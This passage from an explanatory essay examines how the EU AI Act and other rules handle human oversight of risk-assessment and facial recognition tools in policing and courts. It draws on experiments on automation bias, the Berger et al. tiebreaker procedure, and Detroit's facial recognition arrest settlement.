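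The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies many police and court tools as high-risk. These include facial recognition systems that identify people from a distance, tools that help police assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law.

Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement can reduce errors only if people act on what they understand about the output. In the loan experiment, noticing that a model used gender did not lead to fairer decisions.

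Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret a system's output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. The Wisconsin warnings were meant to produce this awareness, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that it did not improve decisions. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject good advice.

Article 14 has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, which includes face searches. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore exempt its police, even though their mistakes can lead to innocent people being jailed.

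The two-person rule is most useful if the two people make different mistakes. In the earlier face-search example, one detective comparing the faces from 100 searches would leave about 40 guilty and 500 innocent candidates. Two detectives who err independently would leave about 36 guilty and 250 innocent, so the chance that a remaining candidate is guilty rises only from 7% to 13%. Two people looking at the same lookalike will often make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller still. The second person should not know what the first decided, because Howard and colleagues found that a human's verdict sways people as much as a computer's.

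Article 26 forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a face search of recorded images, and Article 5 contains a similar ban for live systems. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a detective who has compared the photographs, or shown them to a witness, can say that the decision did not rest on the software alone. Yet both checks only test again whether the faces look alike.

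Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the person affected. Someone can ask the police force or court for a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right has several limits:

- It covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, except critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
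- EU or national law can restrict the right.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The affected person is in some ways better placed than an officer to use an explanation. He knows how often police have arrested him and where he was on the day of the crime, and he has good reason to check because he suffers most of the harm from a mistake. But he gets the explanation after the decision, when he may already be in custody, and an account of the system's role need not include the weights used to calculate his score. He may also challenge a correct decision, so someone still has to judge his objection.

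Gultekin-Várkonyi warns that the Act's guarantees could remain largely formal unless people can effectively scrutinise the output. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. An amending law delayed them for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including policing and justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

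### Changing the order

A person who decides before seeing the tool's output has at least looked at the case. Making people choose first was one of the cognitive forcing designs that together reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment. The evidence from predicting reoffending is less encouraging.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see a tool's prediction before or after making their own. They asked 531 online workers to each predict whether 40 offenders would be rearrested, using profiles from Pennsylvania's criminal courts. For the first 14 offenders, participants learned whether the person had been rearrested. For the other 26, they also got a tool's prediction. Some saw it immediately, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it.

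Fogliato and colleagues found that participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions, meaning that seeing the prediction first did not pull their answers towards it. But participants assessed most cases in less than ten seconds. People who decide that quickly have hardly formed an independent judgement, so it matters little whether they see the prediction before or after deciding. Seeing the score first could have more effect on a judge who reads the police report and hears both lawyers, because that judge would otherwise form an independent view.

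The order did matter in an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy on detecting deception. Participants watched contestants talk before a high-stakes choice in the television show *Golden Balls* and predicted whether each would cooperate. They relied significantly more on an algorithm's flags when they saw them before the video rather than after it.

More reliance was probably an improvement there, because the algorithms predicted the contestants' choices significantly better than people did. Deciding first can therefore prevent over-reliance on a poor tool, but it can also make people rely too little on a good one. A police force would need to know how accurate its officers and its tool are before choosing whether officers should decide before or after seeing the advice. Recording officers' first decisions as well as their final ones would at least show how often the tool changes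 their minds.

### Groups that see the advice together

A second person may not help if both people see the tool's output and discuss it. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues compared groups and individuals judging the risk of reoffending with an AI's help. The groups relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

Groups were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their decisions were fairer by one measure, equal accuracy across groups of defendants. But working with a partner did not protect them against the AI's errors, just as it had not protected Skitka's two-person crews.

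One possible reason is that the group treats the AI's advice like the opinion of another member. If two people disagree, the one who agrees with the advice can point to it, and the other may give way even when she is right. A parole board that reads a risk score before its discussion could have the same problem.

### Keeping the judgements apart

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's output before deciding. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides the case by majority vote.

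If a person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

The terms are the chances that the first person and the AI are both right, that both people are right and the AI is wrong, and that only the first person is wrong. In the study by Liu and colleagues, accuracy on older COMPAS defendants was 60% for unaided people (h = 0.60) and 65.5% for the AI (a = 0.655). These values give 67%, slightly better than the AI alone, but only if the two people and the AI make different mistakes.

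Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting rearrests. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, though the gain for beer reviews was negligible.

The rearrest data came from Fogliato's participants who had made their own prediction first. In these data the gain was 5.8 points (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1), with a tool that was right in 67% of cases. The procedure used an average of 1.38 people per case. The gain was much larger when the person who judged first was less accurate. It was 11.5 points for the least accurate third of participants, 3.2 for the middle third and 0.4 for the most accurate third, which is consistent with no gain. A court with good judges might therefore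 gain little.

Higher accuracy did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed, averaged over all ten datasets.

| | Same person, after seeing the AI's advice | Second person, without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice usually kept their own answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected about two-thirds of its corrections. The independent second person accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. This person agreed with the AI in 53% of the cases where the AI was wrong and the first person was right, which suggests that people and AI find many of the same cases difficult.

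Over all cases, including those where the first person and the AI agreed, the procedure was right 10.4 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. At these rates, it improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. It does not suit a force that wants to catch the tool's errors even if that means losing good advice. The procedure correctly identified more positive cases in every dataset, but more negative cases in only half of them. This matters in criminal justice because, when predicting rearrest, a negative case is someone who will not be rearrested, and a mistake could keep that person in prison.

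The researchers also compared the procedure with AI advice that came with explanations. The procedure was clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. None of these comparisons involved reoffending, so the rearrest result shows only that the procedure was more accurate than unexplained advice.

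In these comparisons, Berger and colleagues calculated what the procedure would have produced by pairing answers that people had already given on their own, so nobody actually carried it out. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the tool had disagreed, and might guess which of them had recommended detention. The procedure could also conflict with the *Loomis* decision. If one judge favours probation and another favours prison, the score would decide the outcome, and the Wisconsin court said that a score may not be the deciding factor.

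### A match is not enough for an arrest

Some rules require other evidence rather than trying to improve anyone's judgement of the tool's output. Detroit adopted one after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of a false facial recognition match. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, describes the terms of the 2024 court settlement. Police may not put someone in a line-up based on a match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based on a match and the resulting line-up identification. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

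This is stricter than a ban on relying "solely" on the software, because it treats the line-up as part of the same lead. Eurasia Review suggests asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime if an investigator removed the software's suggestion from the file.

Such a rule would prevent nearly all the wrongful arrests in the face-search example. If police arrested every candidate whom both a detective and a witness accepted, 100 searches would lead to the arrest of about 32 guilty people and 200 innocent ones. If they instead waited for phone records placing the candidate at the scene, and could get usable records in half the cases, they would arrest about 20 guilty people and five innocent ones. The other 12 culprits would stay free unless police found other evidence against them.

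Western Australia's police policy has a similar rule for live facial recognition, under which an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest or for using other police powers. In a 2026 trial, cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The force gave its error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned, but the more useful figure for an officer responding to an alert is the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.8%, or about one in 26. The rule therefore matters to people who are wrongly flagged, even when the error rate per scan is low.

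Eurasia Review gives no figures on how Detroit's detectives have applied the settlement, so it does not show whether they obey its terms. Some detectives may not know the terms, as the Home Office survey found with Britain's comparable limit on facial recognition matches. Detectives have to document the required evidence, so an auditor could check Detroit's warrant applications for it.

Review by a supervisor is also limited, because the supervisor may see only the evidence the detective chose to include. A detective who already has a suspect can usually find something that fits, such as an old conviction or a home near the scene. In the Jacksonville Beach case, the investigator allegedly left the contrary evidence out of his application. A rule that requires evidence against the suspect should therefore also require the detective to report evidence in the suspect's favour.

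### What each measure costs and could catch

The table compares explanations with the alternatives for two errors from earlier examples: a "high" rating based on two arrests that belong to another man, and an innocent lookalike in a face search.

| Measure | Main cost | Miscounted arrests | Innocent lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the officer | Reading time, and possible persuasion | Yes, if she compares it with the file | Rarely |
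| Written warning | Almost nothing, unless it causes general distrust | Only if it sends her to the file | Only if it sends her to other evidence |
| Deciding first | Full work on every case | Yes, if she reads the file | No, because the search supplies the suspect |
| Separate second check | Another person's time | Yes, if that person reads the file | Sometimes, but resemblance can fool both |
| Independent judgements with a tiebreaker | Extra time when the first person and the tool disagree | Often, if both people read the file | Not designed for this task |
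| Evidence beyond the match | Investigators' time, and some culprits missed | Not designed for this task | Usually |
| Explanation for the affected person | Time to answer requests and objections | Yes, because he knows his record | Yes, if he can show where he was, but perhaps only after arrest |

Most of the measures that could catch the miscounted arrests work by having someone compare the rating with a correct record. An explanation can speed up that comparison by giving the case numbers, so it may be more useful when a check is required. None of the measures can identify which of 100 men correctly rated at 70% risk will stay out of trouble.

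Whether an extra check is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes. Suppose a police force used the tiebreaker procedure for 1,000 custody decisions, with the same results as in the rearrest data. The force would need about 380 extra assessments and would make about 58 more correct decisions than officers who saw the tool's advice. If each assessment took 20 minutes, each additional correct decision would take a little over two hours of work. These decisions would spare some harmless people a night in a cell and keep some dangerous people from being released too early.
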